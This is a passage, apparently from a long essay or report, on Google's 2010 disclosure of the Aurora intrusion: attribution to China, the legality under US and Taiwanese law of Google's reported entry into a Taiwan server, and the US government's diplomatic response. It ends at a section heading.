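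Google's engineers told the Times that they doubted anyone but a government could manage something so broad and well organised, but conceded that even their operation in Taiwan could not provide "airtight" evidence. They could tell from the server there how large the campaign was, but not who had ordered it.

A relay server might hold stolen files, the intruders' tools and a list of the addresses that had connected to it. If one of those addresses belonged to Jiaotong, Google would have needed the university's records to find out which computer it was and whether an outsider had been controlling it. If the computer was a student's, Google would also have needed the student's messages or bank records to learn who had requested or paid for the work. Only investigators from China, whose government was the suspect, could have lawfully collected this evidence.

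The engineers therefore had to reason from scale and motive. James Lewis, a security scholar who had advised the White House, did the same when he told the Times that the Chinese government had been caught "with its hand in the cookie jar". He said the case would not hold up in court, but he thought only one government was so obsessed with Tibet. His argument makes China the leading suspect, but it does not distinguish between an official operation and hackers acting on their own who knew what officials would want. It also depends on identifying the intruders' motive correctly, and Google's investigators told the Times that they could not determine the goal.

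### The surveillance database

In May 2013, the Washington Post report *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data* (Nakashima, 2013) suggested another possible motive for the intrusion. According to the report, the intruders had reached a database with years of information on US surveillance orders, including thousands of orders from judges to monitor suspects' e-mail. Some were classified orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs the monitoring of foreign spies and other foreign targets.

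Her sources, current and former officials, believed that the intruders wanted to learn which Chinese agents in the United States were being watched. An agent who learned he was being watched could destroy evidence or leave the country. China could also leave him in place and feed the Americans false information through him. It was unclear how much the intruders had learned. The FBI checked whether people under surveillance had switched to other ways of communicating and concluded that the breach had not damaged national security.

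Nakashima's report drew on several former officials and matches what an anonymous source told Computerworld in January 2010, but some of its details are unreliable. Nakashima wrote that Google had announced the theft of its search engine's source code, but the announcement mentioned only "intellectual property". Her sources also said the hackers had been inside Google for at least a year, while people involved in the investigation had told the New York Times that the attacks might have begun in April 2009.

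David Aucsmith, a Microsoft executive, seemed to provide independent support when he told a conference that the attackers were looking for accounts under lawful wiretap orders, "at least in our case". He later withdrew this. According to SC Magazine's *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring*, he said he should have made clear that he was repeating what he had read about a "backdoor access system created by Google in order to comply with government search warrants". His words closely match a passage by the security expert Bruce Schneier, which Schwartz quotes. Schneier had relied on Computerworld's unconfirmed story, so Aucsmith was probably repeating the same anonymous source from 2010.

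If the officials were right, the case against the Chinese state is stronger, because an intelligence service would badly want a list of suspected Chinese spies, while a patriotic student would have little use for one and a business rival none. This is still an argument from motive. Most of the orders in such a database would probably concern ordinary crime, so criminals might want to see them too. The intruders might also have been looking for activists' e-mail and found the surveillance records along the way, because a system that answers search warrants would lead to information about users' accounts.

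The database also suggests that Google's announcement gave an incomplete account of the motive. Google had said that a primary goal of the attack was to reach the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It justified going public partly by "the security and human rights implications" of its discovery, in a passage that History of Information reproduces. This may all have been true, but Google did not mention the surveillance orders, which were perhaps the most valuable target.

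Google probably knew about the database when it made its announcement. Nakashima did not date the discovery, but Computerworld's source placed it shortly before Christmas, almost three weeks earlier. Google may have left the database out without intending to mislead the public. Some of the orders were classified, and a public statement would have told the Chinese government that the Americans knew what it might have seen.

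Google told the FBI soon after it found the breach, and the bureau's director briefed President Obama. But when an FBI agent came to Mountain View to investigate, Google refused access because it had no guarantees about how far the investigation would go. The government had received Google's findings from Taiwan, but the two sides argued for months over whether the FBI could see the technical logs from Google's own network.

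### What entering the server added

Most of the public case against China did not depend on access to the Taiwan server. Stewart found the Chinese code in the malware, and O'Gorman and McDonald compared Trojans from different attacks. Investigators traced the attack to the schools using evidence from a military contractor. The surveillance database was in Google's own network.

Google reportedly used the server mainly to learn about the other victims, which it could not have done from its own logs. This also strengthened the case that a state was responsible, since the engineers suspected one mainly because the campaign was so broad and well organised. Google may also have found the intruders' mainland Chinese addresses on the server, which would have given investigators the next computer to look for.

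Outsiders could not check any of this because Google did not publish the server's records. A single look inside the server was also less useful for identifying people than long observation, which Mandiant later relied on in its work on Chinese army hackers. Google had at most a few weeks in Taiwan.

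## Whether entering the server was legal

If Google entered the Taiwan server without permission, it probably committed a crime under US law, even if its engineers only looked around. The law has no express exception for a victim pursuing a thief. But the question seems never to have reached a court, and some lawyers think the victim would win. Google is not known to have been charged. If the server's owner let Google in, Google probably committed no crime.

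### The elements of the offence

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, now in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer".

Huang, then a law student, applied this to Google in *Proposing a Self-Help Privilege for Victims of Cyber Attacks* (George Washington Law Review, 2014). He took his facts from the New York Times account and assumed that the server's owner had not agreed to the entry. On that basis, he thought Google had probably committed the offence.

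Two of the elements are easy to meet. An engineer who logs in to a server on purpose accesses it intentionally, whatever the reason, and reading its logs counts as obtaining information. Huang compares this to a 2011 case in which an appeals court held that trying to log in to someone else's e-mail account and read the messages was clearly a violation.

The Act does not define authorisation, and most of the argument about hack-backs is over this word. The Department of Justice's manual for federal prosecutors, *Prosecuting Computer Crimes* (2015), discusses it at length. The department wrote the text around 2010, so it describes the law as it stood when Google reportedly entered the server. According to the manual, the difficult cases involve insiders, such as employees who misuse their accounts. Someone with no right to use a computer is an outsider, and any access by an outsider is unauthorised.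 Google would have been an outsider even if it had logged in with the intruders' password, because intruders who had hijacked the server could not give permission on the owner's behalf.

The term "protected computer" covers almost any computer connected to the internet, whether or not it has any security. Since 2001 it has expressly included computers abroad whose use affects US commerce or communication. According to the manual, this change covers, among others, attackers in the United States who break into computers in other countries. A server in Taiwan receiving files from California would seem to qualify.

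Huang agreed that the server was covered, but the case he relied on, *United States v. Ivanov*, supports this only weakly, and the wording of the statute is better evidence. Ivanov hacked into computers in Connecticut from Russia, so the case shows that the Act can reach a hacker who is abroad. Google's engineers were presumably in California, and it was the computer that was abroad. Huang conceded in a footnote that it was unclear how courts would treat foreign computers.

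A first conviction carries a maximum of one year in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum prison term rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, was furthering another crime or civil wrong under US law, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A company can pay a fine but cannot go to prison, so the engineers who entered the server would have taken a greater risk than Google.

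### Problems with Huang's analysis

Huang concluded that Google had probably committed a misdemeanour but could not be successfully sued. Both conclusions may be too favourable to Google.

His discussion of Google's case does not consider the conditions that raise the maximum sentence to five years, which would make the offence a felony. One condition is that the information obtained was worth more than $5,000. If Google's engineers saw only a list of infected computers, its value would be hard to estimate, but if they opened stolen source code, a prosecutor could easily argue that it was worth more than that. Another condition is that the offender acted for commercial advantage. A prosecutor might say that Google did so by protecting its business, but this argument is weaker because Google was not trying to gain anything from the server's owner.

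The Act lets a victim sue over a "loss" of $5,000, and it defines loss to include the cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. A small business in Taiwan that hired a security firm to find out who had been in its server could spend that much even if Google had changed nothing. This is a problem for Huang's argument that the Act allows a suit only for harm more tangible than someone entering a computer and obtaining information, such as $5,000 in damage.

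The business would still have had a difficult case. It would have had to learn that Google had entered the server, separate the cost of Google's entry from the cost of the original break-in, and sue within two years. Because of these obstacles, Huang was probably right that Google faced little risk of a lawsuit, even though the statute does not rule one out.

Huang also considered trespass to chattels, a civil claim for interfering with someone's movable property. In 2003, the Supreme Court of California rejected such a claim by Intel over a few thousand unwanted e-mails because they had not impaired its computers. Reading a server's logs once would interfere with it even less, so his conclusion on this point seems sound.

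### Looking, copying and deleting

Read-only access is not a defence under the CFAA, but it does keep the possible sentence down.

| What the victim does on the server | How the Act treats it | Maximum prison term, first conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Reads logs or lists of files | Obtaining information | One year, or five if one of the aggravating conditions applies |
| Copies files | Obtaining information | The same, but a copy makes it easier to prove what the victim obtained and what it was worth |
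| Deletes or alters files | Causing damage | Ten years if intentional and five if reckless, where the harm is serious enough; otherwise one year |

The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Either a loss of $5,000 or damage to ten or more computers makes the harm serious. A company that deleted its own stolen files from the server would probably have caused damage in this sense, because the definition does not depend on who originally owned the files. If Harris is right that Google destroyed nothing, it avoided the heaviest penalties.

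Watching the intruders at work could break a separate law, the Wiretap Act. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) warn in *Cyber Offense* that intercepting electronic communications can lead to criminal liability under the act. This might have been a concern if "taking over" the server meant following the intruders' traffic as it passed through, but not if Google's engineers only read stored files.

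### Whether a victim may follow its own data

Harris viewed Google's conduct more leniently than Huang did. He compared it to a homeowner following a robber home, which is legal. The comparison works for most of the investigation. When Google used its own logs to trace its files to an address in Taiwan, it was in effect following the robber on a public street. Entering the server was more like going into the house, and the server may have belonged to another of the intruders' victims.

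Stewart Baker, a lawyer who had worked for the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, argued that even entering a server used in an attack might be lawful. He debated this on a legal blog with Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer crimes prosecutor. Baker's law firm collected their posts in 2012, along with an older exchange between Kerr and the law professor Eugene Volokh (Baker, Kerr and Volokh, *The Hackback Debate*, 2012). None of the posts discusses Google's entry, but it closely resembles Baker's main example, in which a victim breaks into a control server to find out who is behind an attack.

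Baker concluded that prosecuting a victim for entering the thief's server would almost certainly fail, because the law does not define authorisation. The server's owner can say that nobody else has a right to look inside, and the victim can reply that the data is his and that he may follow it wherever the thief takes it. Baker thought both positions were plausible, and courts generally read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour.

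Baker extended this to servers owned by innocent people. He argued that an owner whose machine a hacker controls has already lost his privacy, and loses little more if a victim looks for evidence there. The server may also hold the records of hundreds of other victims who do not know they have been robbed. This fits Aurora well, since Google reportedly learned about the other companies from the server and then warned them. But Baker accepted that the argument would fail if the victim damaged an innocent person's machine.

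Kerr replied that the CFAA is a trespass law, so the owner of the computer decides who may enter. He wrote that you may not break into a neighbour's house to get back a baseball glove he borrowed. The Act also distinguishes between computers and data, since it prohibits unauthorised access to a computer and most of its offences add a further element, such as obtaining information. In Kerr's view, a right to the data therefore cannot authorise anyone to enter the computer.

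Kerr also thought Baker's reading would have absurd results. A record company could hack the computer of anyone it suspected of pirating songs. And if rights in data could authorise access, a hacking victim could forbid the hacker to use his own computer. Baker answered that courts could set limits, for example by requiring probable cause, the standard of evidence that police need for a search. Kerr said this meant asking judges to write a new law, which was a job for Congress.

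Baker's best textual argument relied on a neighbouring phrase in the Act, which says that people exceed their authorised access if they obtain information they are not "entitled" to obtain. He took this to mean that authorisation depends on a person's rights in general and not only on who owns the computer. But the phrase describes someone who already has permission to use the machine, and Google had none. Baker's argument about following stolen property also covers only part of what Google reportedly did. It might justify looking for Google's own files, but not looking at Adobe's.

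Kerr thought Baker would do better to admit that the access was unauthorised and plead necessity, the defence that breaking the law was the only way to prevent a greater harm. Federal law may not recognise this defence. Even if it does, Google would have had to explain why it could not have called the FBI or the hosting company first.

Volokh had suggested a different defence in the earlier exchange. Courts allow self-defence in assault cases even though federal assault law does not mention it, and he argued that they could likewise allow defence of property in hacking cases. Kerr doubted that Congress had intended this, because when it passed the Act in 1986 it made an exception for law enforcement and intelligence agencies but none for victims. He also acknowledged that there were no cases yet, so both men were guessing at what a court would do. Volokh's argument fits Google less well than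 it fits a company that shuts down an attack in progress, because looking at a server to identify a thief does not itself protect anything.

Kerr has the better reading of the statute. Huang agreed with him that a self-help defence would probably fail, though his agreement is not fully independent because he thanked Kerr for help with the article. Huang wanted Congress to create a limited right for victims to enter attackers' computers, and he offered Google's response as a model of how to use it. He would hardly have needed to propose this right if the law already allowed such entry.

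Baker's argument is more persuasive as a prediction about prosecutors. As he pointed out on The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog that hosted the debate, the Justice Department's own warning is not categorical. Its manual tells companies that they "should not take any offensive measures", such as hacking back, and that doing so "may be illegal, regardless of the motive". It also warns that most attacks come from innocent people's hijacked computers, which a hack-back could damage. Baker took "may" as a sign that the department was unsure of the law, but it could equally be a lawyer's caution in a manual that covers many situations.

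### The law in Taiwan

Google would also have had to consider the law of Taiwan, where the server stood. Article 358 of its Criminal Code makes it a crime to enter another person's computer "without reason" by using that person's password, breaking the computer's protection or exploiting a flaw in it. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Article 359 covers obtaining, deleting or altering someone's data where this causes harm, and carries up to five years. Google's engineers could have committed these offences from California, because Taiwan treats a crime as committed on its territory if the result occurs there.

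The words "without reason" in Taiwanese law might have given Google a better defence than it had under US law, because it could have argued that catching a thief was a good reason to enter the server. A Taiwanese court could have replied that Google should have called the police instead.

Prosecutors in Taiwan generally need a complaint from the victim before they can bring these charges, so the server's owner would have had to learn of the entry and complain. An owner who learned this way that hackers had been using the machine might have been more grateful than angry. An owner who was working with the hackers would have had good reason to avoid the police.

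The main press accounts of the entry mention no complaint or investigation in Taiwan. This is weak evidence that there was none, because Computerworld and The New York Times published their accounts within two days of Google's announcement, too early to report such a step.

### Why nobody is known to have charged Google

By June 2018, no US company had faced charges for hacking back, according to Hackett. He quoted a former Justice Department official who had told Nicholas Schmidle of the New Yorker that the optics would be "awfully poor" if the department prosecuted a company for retaliating against foreign hackers. The official could not imagine a jury convicting anyone for it. The official was speaking generally, but Google's case would have been especially unattractive to a prosecutor because the company had given the government its findings, warned other victims, and reportedly done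 no damage.

Another reason Huang gave was that the government had implicitly approved of what Google did. He pointed out that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton responded to Google's announcement by asking questions about China's conduct and praised Google in a speech later that month. In his view, this essentially signaled to Google that there would be no criminal investigation.

Clinton's statements do not show that she approved of the entry or even knew how Google had obtained its evidence. She first commented on 12 January, before the press had reported any entry into a server, and she was responding to an announcement that did not mention one. Her support for Google's stand against hacking and censorship would have made a prosecution awkward, but the State Department does not decide whom to prosecute.

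There may also have been too little evidence for a trial. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the server's owner had not given permission, which probably meant finding a witness in Taiwan. They would have needed Google's records of what its engineers did, and Google was then refusing to let the FBI see logs from its own network.

None of this gave Google permission, because a decision not to prosecute does not change the law. The department could have changed its mind until the general five-year time limit for federal charges ran out, around January 2015. The server's owner and the Taiwanese authorities could also have acted, whatever the US government wanted. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised investigations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but in the Times account Google went to the government after it had looked at the server, and reporting the results to the FBI is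 different from acting on its instructions.

Justice Department officials also continued to oppose hack-backs in public. Defense Daily reported that Leslie Caldwell, then head of the department's criminal division, told a conference that private hacking back was illegal and unhelpful. A company that planned its own entry based on Google's experience would be relying on the department not to enforce its stated view of the law.

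In 2018, legislators in the US state of Georgia passed a computer crime bill that would have permitted some hack-backs by exempting "active defense" measures. Google and Microsoft asked the governor, Nathan Deal, to veto it because they feared the exemption would let companies break into other people's networks in the name of security. Deal vetoed the bill that May. Google may not have regretted what it did in 2009, since a company can believe that its own engineers acted carefully and still not want every other company to have the same power. The exemption would not have protected anyone from federal charges under the CFAA.

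### US law in 2026

Congress has not legalised hack-backs since Aurora. The U.S. Code lists only one substantive amendment to this part of the CFAA after 2008, a change in 2020 that added voting systems. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act by ruling that someone who is allowed to use an account does not commit a crime merely by using it for an improper purpose. Raghavan and colleagues, lawyers at Crowell & Moring, doubt that the ruling would help a company that enters an attacker's system, because the company never had permission to enter.

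In 2022, the Justice Department directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. Google's reported aim in entering the server in Taiwan was to identify the intruders and see what they had taken, so the policy would probably not have covered the entry.

More recent legal advice largely agrees with the old manual. In October 2025, John Carlin, a former senior Justice Department official, published a paper on hack-backs, which he defined broadly enough to include collecting evidence about an attacker (Friedman, *Former DOJ cyber official details considerations for 'hack back' tactics*, 2025). He concluded that victims may take measures on their own systems but probably may not legally access the hacker's system without government authorisation (excerpted in Schneier on Security, *On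 Hacking Back*, 2025).

The government has not loosened its rules, although its language has become more encouraging. The Trump administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to "unleash the private sector" through incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. But Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration was not asking companies to conduct offensive operations. In late May, Raghavan and colleagues still thought a company needed explicit government authorisation before conducting such operations.

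They put the legal boundary at the edge of the company's own network. A company may set traps there and record what an intruder does. It may also plant a file that sends an alert when opened, but the company could be violating the CFAA if the file keeps reporting after the intruder has taken it. The same boundary applies to an AI agent defending a network. If the agent follows an attacker onto a third party's computer, the company that deployed it may be liable for the unauthorised access.

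Companies that want to act beyond their own networks can ask a court. As Huang describes it, the company files a complaint against the unknown hackers, and the court can order US Marshals to seize their servers and hand them to the company's experts for analysis. The court can also order a domain registry to take away the domain names the hackers are using. Microsoft obtained an early order of this second kind in February 2010, a month after Google's announcement, so the method was barely available when Google was investigating Aurora. Google has since gone to court against two networks of hijacked computers, Glupteba in 2021 and BadBox 2.0 in 2025, as Lawfare reported. In 2026 its new disruption unit took down dozens of domain names belonging to IPIDEA, a service that routes traffic through other people's home connections.

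A US court could have ordered the seizure of a server in Texas, but not of the one in Taiwan. It could also have ordered the seizure of any US-registered domain names that pointed to the Taiwan server, which would have interrupted the intruders but not shown Google what was on the server. Google would still have needed the consent of the owner or the host, or the help of the Taiwanese authorities, to look inside lawfully.

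## How Google made its accusation and how Washington responded

Google said the attack had come from China but did not say the Chinese government was behind it. US officials supported Google's stand on censorship and asked Beijing for an explanation, but they left the accusation to Google. Their main public statements that January did not mention the server in Taiwan.

### The wording of the announcement

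Drummond's post of 12 January 2010 began with the intrusion, which he called "highly sophisticated and targeted" and "originating from China". The second phrase describes only where the attack came from, and would be true of the Chinese army, a criminal gang in Shanghai or a student acting alone. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China noted that Google had not said the government was responsible. Google used "originating from China" again in an update on 22 March, so it had probably chosen the words deliberately.

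The rest of the post made it fairly clear that Google suspected the Chinese state was involved. Drummond described the attempt on the activists' e-mail, then listed the attacks and "the surveillance they have uncovered" among his reasons for no longer censoring google.cn. This reasoning makes little sense if Google blamed ordinary criminals, since a theft by them would give a company no obvious reason to stop obeying local censorship rules.

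Drummond also linked to further reading on "these kinds of attacks". *Google's new approach to China* (Cameron, 2010), a copy of the post on a mailing list, preserves the link addresses. One led to a paper on China's cyber capabilities by Northrop Grumman, the defence company, on the website of a commission that advises Congress. Another led to a presentation on GhostNet, a spying network that Canadian researchers had exposed in March 2009. *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010) reports that those researchers had traced GhostNet to China but stopped short of directly accusing the government. Google likewise traced the attack on it to China without directly accusing the government.

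Google described the attack as "originating from China", a claim it could defend even though its engineers could not prove that the government had ordered the attack. This careful wording also let Beijing treat the hackers as criminals without admitting anything, which mattered because Google still hoped to negotiate an uncensored search engine "within the law". Drummond praised China's economic reforms for lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. He also stressed that executives in the United States had made the decision without the knowledge of Google's staff in China, presumably to protect those employees from reprisals.

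Many readers would have missed the distinction, because "China" can mean either the country or its government. Douglas Paal, a former unofficial US representative in Taiwan, wrote that Google had "pointed unambiguously to China" as the source of the hacking (Paal (2010), in *China-U.S.: Google Is Just the Beginning*). A White House spokesman referred to the intrusion "that Google attributes to China". Neither man said whether he meant the country or the government.

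### Whom Google told beforehand

Google had alerted US intelligence and law enforcement officials during its investigation and had begun to warn activists. In early January, officials at Stanford University told Tenzin Seldon, a 20-year-old student and Tibetan activist, to contact Google. She told Helft and Markoff that Drummond had said someone in China had hacked her Gmail account. Google examined her laptop and found no malware, but confirmed that someone had entered the account. A Google spokesman said the company went public partly to alert other activists. Google was still notifying the other companies on 12 January, so some of them may have read about the attacks before Google reached them.

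The State Department seems to have had about a day's notice of the announcement. Harris writes that James Steinberg, the deputy secretary of state, was at a cocktail party in Washington on 11 January when an aide brought him an urgent message that Google was about to issue a public statement about Chinese spying. Harris does not name his source for this scene, but it was probably Steinberg, whom he quotes on the episode.

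Official statements from the time are vaguer but do not contradict this account. Clinton said Google had briefed "us" on its allegations, and the White House press secretary, Robert Gibbs, said Google had briefed the White House on its decision, but neither said when. Gibbs told reporters there had been "conversations and discussions" and declined to say much more, according to AFP's *White House backs 'free Internet' in Google-China dispute* (2010).

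Two e-mails that the State Department later released also suggest that Google gave little warning. Clinton was due to dine with several technology executives on 7 January. In *Your technology dinner this evening* (Balderston, 2015), a member of her staff suggested that she use the dinner to promote the underfunded American pavilion at the upcoming world's fair in Shanghai. He thought Google was an obvious sponsor, although it had repeatedly put the department off, citing intellectual property problems as a reason. He probably would not have suggested this if he had known what Google was about to publish, but a fundraiser might not have been told about a secret investigation.

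The other e-mail, *Google to Pull Out of China* (Sullivan, 2015), dates from the evening of the announcement. An official sent the full text of the blog post to Jake Sullivan, an aide to Clinton, at 6:11 pm, and Sullivan forwarded it nine minutes later. The post is time-stamped 3:00 pm. If that was California time, the post had been online for eleven minutes when the official sent it. The officials copied the text from Google's public blog, which suggests that they did not have an advance copy. Their subject line overstated the news, since Google had said only that it might have to leave China.

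Harris writes that American officials had considered Google's evidence and decided not to publicise it because relations with China were too fragile, and that Google "disagreed". This is harder to reconcile with a late warning, because if the two sides had argued about it, somebody in the government knew before 11 January that Google might go public. The argument may have stayed within the intelligence agencies, or Steinberg may have been surprised only by the timing. International Business Times' *U.S. and Google take hard line on China Web censorship* reported that it was unclear whether Google and the government had coordinated their moves. The evidence suggests that Google informed the government but did not plan the announcement with it.

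### Washington's response

Clinton responded on the night of 12 January. She called Google's allegations a serious concern and asked Beijing to explain. Her full statement, reprinted in *Google and China* (Anderson, 2010), also said that she would give a speech on internet freedom the following week, so she had probably planned the speech before she knew of Google's announcement. This weakens Harris's suggestion that the speech began a harsher policy that Google had made possible.

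The next day, other officials were more cautious. The White House said it would wait for China's response before commenting, according to CorpWatch's *US/CHINA*, although a spokesman called the intrusion "troubling" and said the government was looking into it. Commerce Secretary Gary Locke also used the word "troubling" and encouraged China to work with Google and other American companies on a secure climate for business. A State Department spokesman placed the dispute within "the range of issues" that normally define relations with China. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who did not have to conduct diplomacy with Beijing, was much warmer. In *Pelosi Statement on Google Announcement on China* (Pelosi, 2010), she commended Google and called its decision an example to businesses and governments.

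On 14 January, Gibbs said that President Obama supported Google's decision to stop censoring its results. Obama himself had said nothing in public about the attack, and the White House had not publicly demanded a Chinese investigation. The New York Times attributed this caution partly to the lack of firm evidence. Officials found it easier to support Google on censorship, since nobody disputed that China censored search results. Also on 14 January, Clinton raised the breach with a Chinese diplomat in Washington.

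The administration also promised a démarche, a formal diplomatic representation to another government. It is unclear when, or whether, the State Department delivered it. At a briefing on 15 January, a reporter told Gibbs that the department was issuing a formal expression of concern that day, and Gibbs did not correct him, according to the White House's *Press Briefing* (2010). But the department's spokesman, P.J. Crowley, told the Washington Post the same day that the démarche would come "in the coming days", according to eWeek. USC US-China Institute's *Talking Points, January 13-27, 2010* (2010) also reports that the department announced that day that it would formally seek an explanation.

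On 19 January, China's Foreign Ministry said that Washington had made no formal representations about Google, according to an American embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2010). Kurt Campbell, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, then told reporters that there had been "multiple meetings" with Chinese authorities and that more would follow (domain-b, *US in talks with China over web freedom, says official*, 21 January 2010). Both statements can be true, since diplomats can discuss a complaint several times before they present it formally.

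Clinton gave her speech, *Internet Freedom* (Clinton, 2010), in Washington on 21 January. She warned that an "information curtain" was descending across much of the world, and she listed China with Tunisia and Uzbekistan among the countries that had increased censorship. She also said that "countries or individuals that engage in cyber attacks should face consequences and international condemnation", but she did not connect this warning to China. According to MIT Technology Review's *Clinton Pressures China Over Google Attack*, she avoided naming the country for much of the speech.

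When Clinton turned to Google in her speech, she asked for more than she had on 12 January. She looked to the Chinese authorities for "a thorough review of the cyber intrusions" and wanted the results to be transparent, as eWeek's *Clinton Touts Internet Freedoms* quotes her. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported this as a demand, although her wording was milder. The Chinese government was the main suspect, so it was unlikely to give an honest answer. But the request let her increase the pressure without saying who was responsible, and a refusal would have made China look worse.

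Neither Clinton nor Gibbs is known to have commented on Google's reported entry into the Taiwan server, although the press had described it by 14 January. The reporter who questioned Gibbs about Google on 15 January did not bring it up either. Anderson had already mentioned it on the technology site Ars Technica, under the heading "Fun fact". Crowley said that every nation should criminalize malicious activity on computer networks. International Business Times reported this as a response to Google's move and did not suggest that it might apply to Google. Officials may have kept quiet because they approved, because they did not know how Google had got in, or because nobody asked.

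### What the government gained and what it gave up

Google's announcement made Chinese spying public without the government having to reveal how it knew about it. Harris writes that corporate executives had spent four years privately urging officials to expose the spying. The government had stayed quiet because making the accusation itself would have required convincing evidence, and much of what it knew came from intelligence. If China learned how its hackers were detected, it could change its methods and shut off the source.

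Google gathered its evidence through its own investigation and chose to publicise the attack. Steinberg told Harris that the announcement let officials discuss the issues "without having to rely on classified sources or sensitive methods". Clinton could ask Beijing about Google's "allegations" without revealing what American agencies knew or whether they agreed, and Google would be responsible if the allegations turned out to be wrong.

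The drawback was that officials could say little more than Google had. Google had published no technical evidence, so Beijing could dismiss the allegation without addressing specifics. To strengthen the case, officials would have had to use the intelligence they were trying to protect.

The government also lost control of the timing. Obama had spent his first year trying to build cooperation with Beijing, and Paal expected 2010 to be difficult even without Google. The administration was preparing to sell arms to Taiwan, Obama was likely to meet the Dalai Lama, and the United States wanted China's vote for new sanctions against Iran. China tested a missile-defence system the week of Google's announcement, and many in Washington took the test as a response to the expected arms sale. A government that wanted to confront China about hacking might have waited for a quieter month, but Google did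 not have to consider these other disputes.

It is hard to say how much damage this did. The arms sale and the Dalai Lama's visit would have caused friction anyway. Much of the anger that followed was about Clinton's speech, which China's Foreign Ministry called harmful to relations, according to Scoop. Foreign technology executives in China told the US embassy that they welcomed Washington's involvement, though they expected it to cause friction, according to another cable on Scoop.

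Steinberg did not seem to mind either. "It was their decision," he told Harris. "I certainly had no objection." But he said this afterwards, once he knew that the dispute had not got out of hand. Harris also writes that some officials had been reluctant to make the matter public, so Google had in effect overruled them. Washington tolerated an accusation that was useful to it, but that does not mean it accepted that companies may start such disputes whenever they like.

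### The NSA agreement and Sergey Brin's clearance

After the attack, Google reportedly made an agreement with the NSA, but almost everything known about it comes from unnamed sources. On 4 February, Nakashima (2010) reported in *Google to enlist NSA to help it ward off cyberattacks* that the two were still finalising the terms. Her sources said that Google had approached the agency shortly after the attacks and that this would be Google's first formal agreement to share information with the NSA. The agency would look for weaknesses in Google's hardware and software and advise on its defences, but would not see users' searches or e-mail. Google and the NSA declined to comment.

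Harris adds that the NSA's general counsel began drafting the agreement on the day of Google's announcement. It was a "cooperative research and development agreement", a type of contract Congress created in 1980 to help companies and government develop technology together. Officials familiar with the arrangement told him Google would provide information about traffic on its networks and receive intelligence about foreign hackers in return.

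That sounds broader than the arrangement Nakashima's sources described, in which Google might share the types of malicious code it had seen but no proprietary data. The two accounts also differ on whether the NSA would help identify the attackers. Nakashima's sources said this was not the focus because it was nearly impossible after the fact, while Harris writes that the agency could help trace intrusions to their source. The terms may have changed after February, or the sources may have described different parts of the same deal.

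The available documents do not settle whether Google and the NSA had an agreement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the NSA for its communications with Google. The agency replied in March 2010 that it would neither confirm nor deny having any relationship with the company, according to the court's opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*. EPIC sued, but in May 2012 an appeals court upheld the refusal because a 1959 law lets the NSA keep its organisation and functions secret, as EPIC explains. The refusal is not evidence of an agreement, since the agency could have given the same answer if none existed.

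Harris also thinks that Google and the NSA probably built a device or technique to monitor intrusions. He bases this partly on an NSA spokeswoman's remark that the agency works with commercial partners to provide "tailored solutions". But she began with "as a general matter" and was describing work for the Defense Department and other national security customers. The NSA's reply to EPIC contained part of the same sentence almost word for word, so her remark looks like a stock answer and is weak evidence about Google.

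According to Harris, the government also gave Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, a temporary security clearance shortly after the announcement so that he could attend a classified briefing on the attack. Harris names no source for this. He suggests that Google could learn at the briefing that analysts had concluded a unit of the Chinese army directed the intrusion. The NSA had been offering temporary clearances to executives since 2008, and hundreds had received one, some for only a day, so Brin's was not a special reward.

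Executives who attended such briefings had to promise not to disclose what they heard. If Brin learned that the army was responsible, Google could not say so publicly, which may be one reason its wording in March was no stronger than in January. The briefing could still have helped Google block hostile internet addresses and decide whether to stay in China.

If these reports are right, the intelligence agencies were willing to work with Google after its engineers had reportedly entered a foreign server, though that does not mean they approved of the entry. The NSA wanted to know what Google had learned about Chinese hackers, and it needed Google's permission to examine the breach. Google meanwhile refused to show the FBI its technical logs, so it was choosing which parts of the government to help and on what terms.

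### How the other victims behaved

Most of the other companies stayed silent, and none of those that spoke in the first days is known to have accused China. Adobe said it had been attacked but did not know whether the same intruders were responsible. Symantec told The New York Times that it was investigating, and Northrop Grumman declined to comment. Yahoo condemned the attack and said it was "aligned with Google", but would not say whether it had been a target. A person who spoke to Helft and Markoff said Yahoo did not believe it had suffered the same attack. A company's silence could therefore mean that it was hiding a breach, was still checking for one, or had nothing to report.

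The companies had reasons to keep quiet. Admitting a breach could worry customers and investors and attract other hackers, and a company that blamed China could lose its business there. William Moss, a public relations adviser in China, wrote on his blog that foreign companies there usually deferred to the authorities to the point of obsequiousness, Anderson reports. Google's market share in China was well behind Baidu's, so it had less to lose than a company that depended on Chinese sales.

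Companies that were not known victims were also slow to support Google. Microsoft said it had not been a target, and its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, questioned whether the attacks were unusual, since every large company faced them. The head of General Motors in China said that cyber attacks were "not on our priority list", according to CorpWatch. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobbying group whose members included Google and Microsoft, was more outspoken, but it complained about censorship as a trade barrier, not about the hacking.

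Few other companies admitted in January 2010 that hackers had broken in. Harris argues that Google's announcement made such admissions easier, which may have been true later. Without other victims willing to describe what they had found, officials in Washington who did not want to use intelligence had to rely mainly on Google's word, which limited what they could say.

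## How Beijing responded and what it cost Google

The Chinese government took almost two weeks to deny that it had attacked Google. Until then its officials mostly said that foreign companies had to obey Chinese law, while newspapers increasingly accused Google of serving the White House. Over the next four years Google lost nearly all its share of Chinese search, probably because it had stopped running a censored search engine for the mainland. Neither Beijing nor Taipei is known to have objected to Google's reported entry into the Taiwan server.

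### The first week

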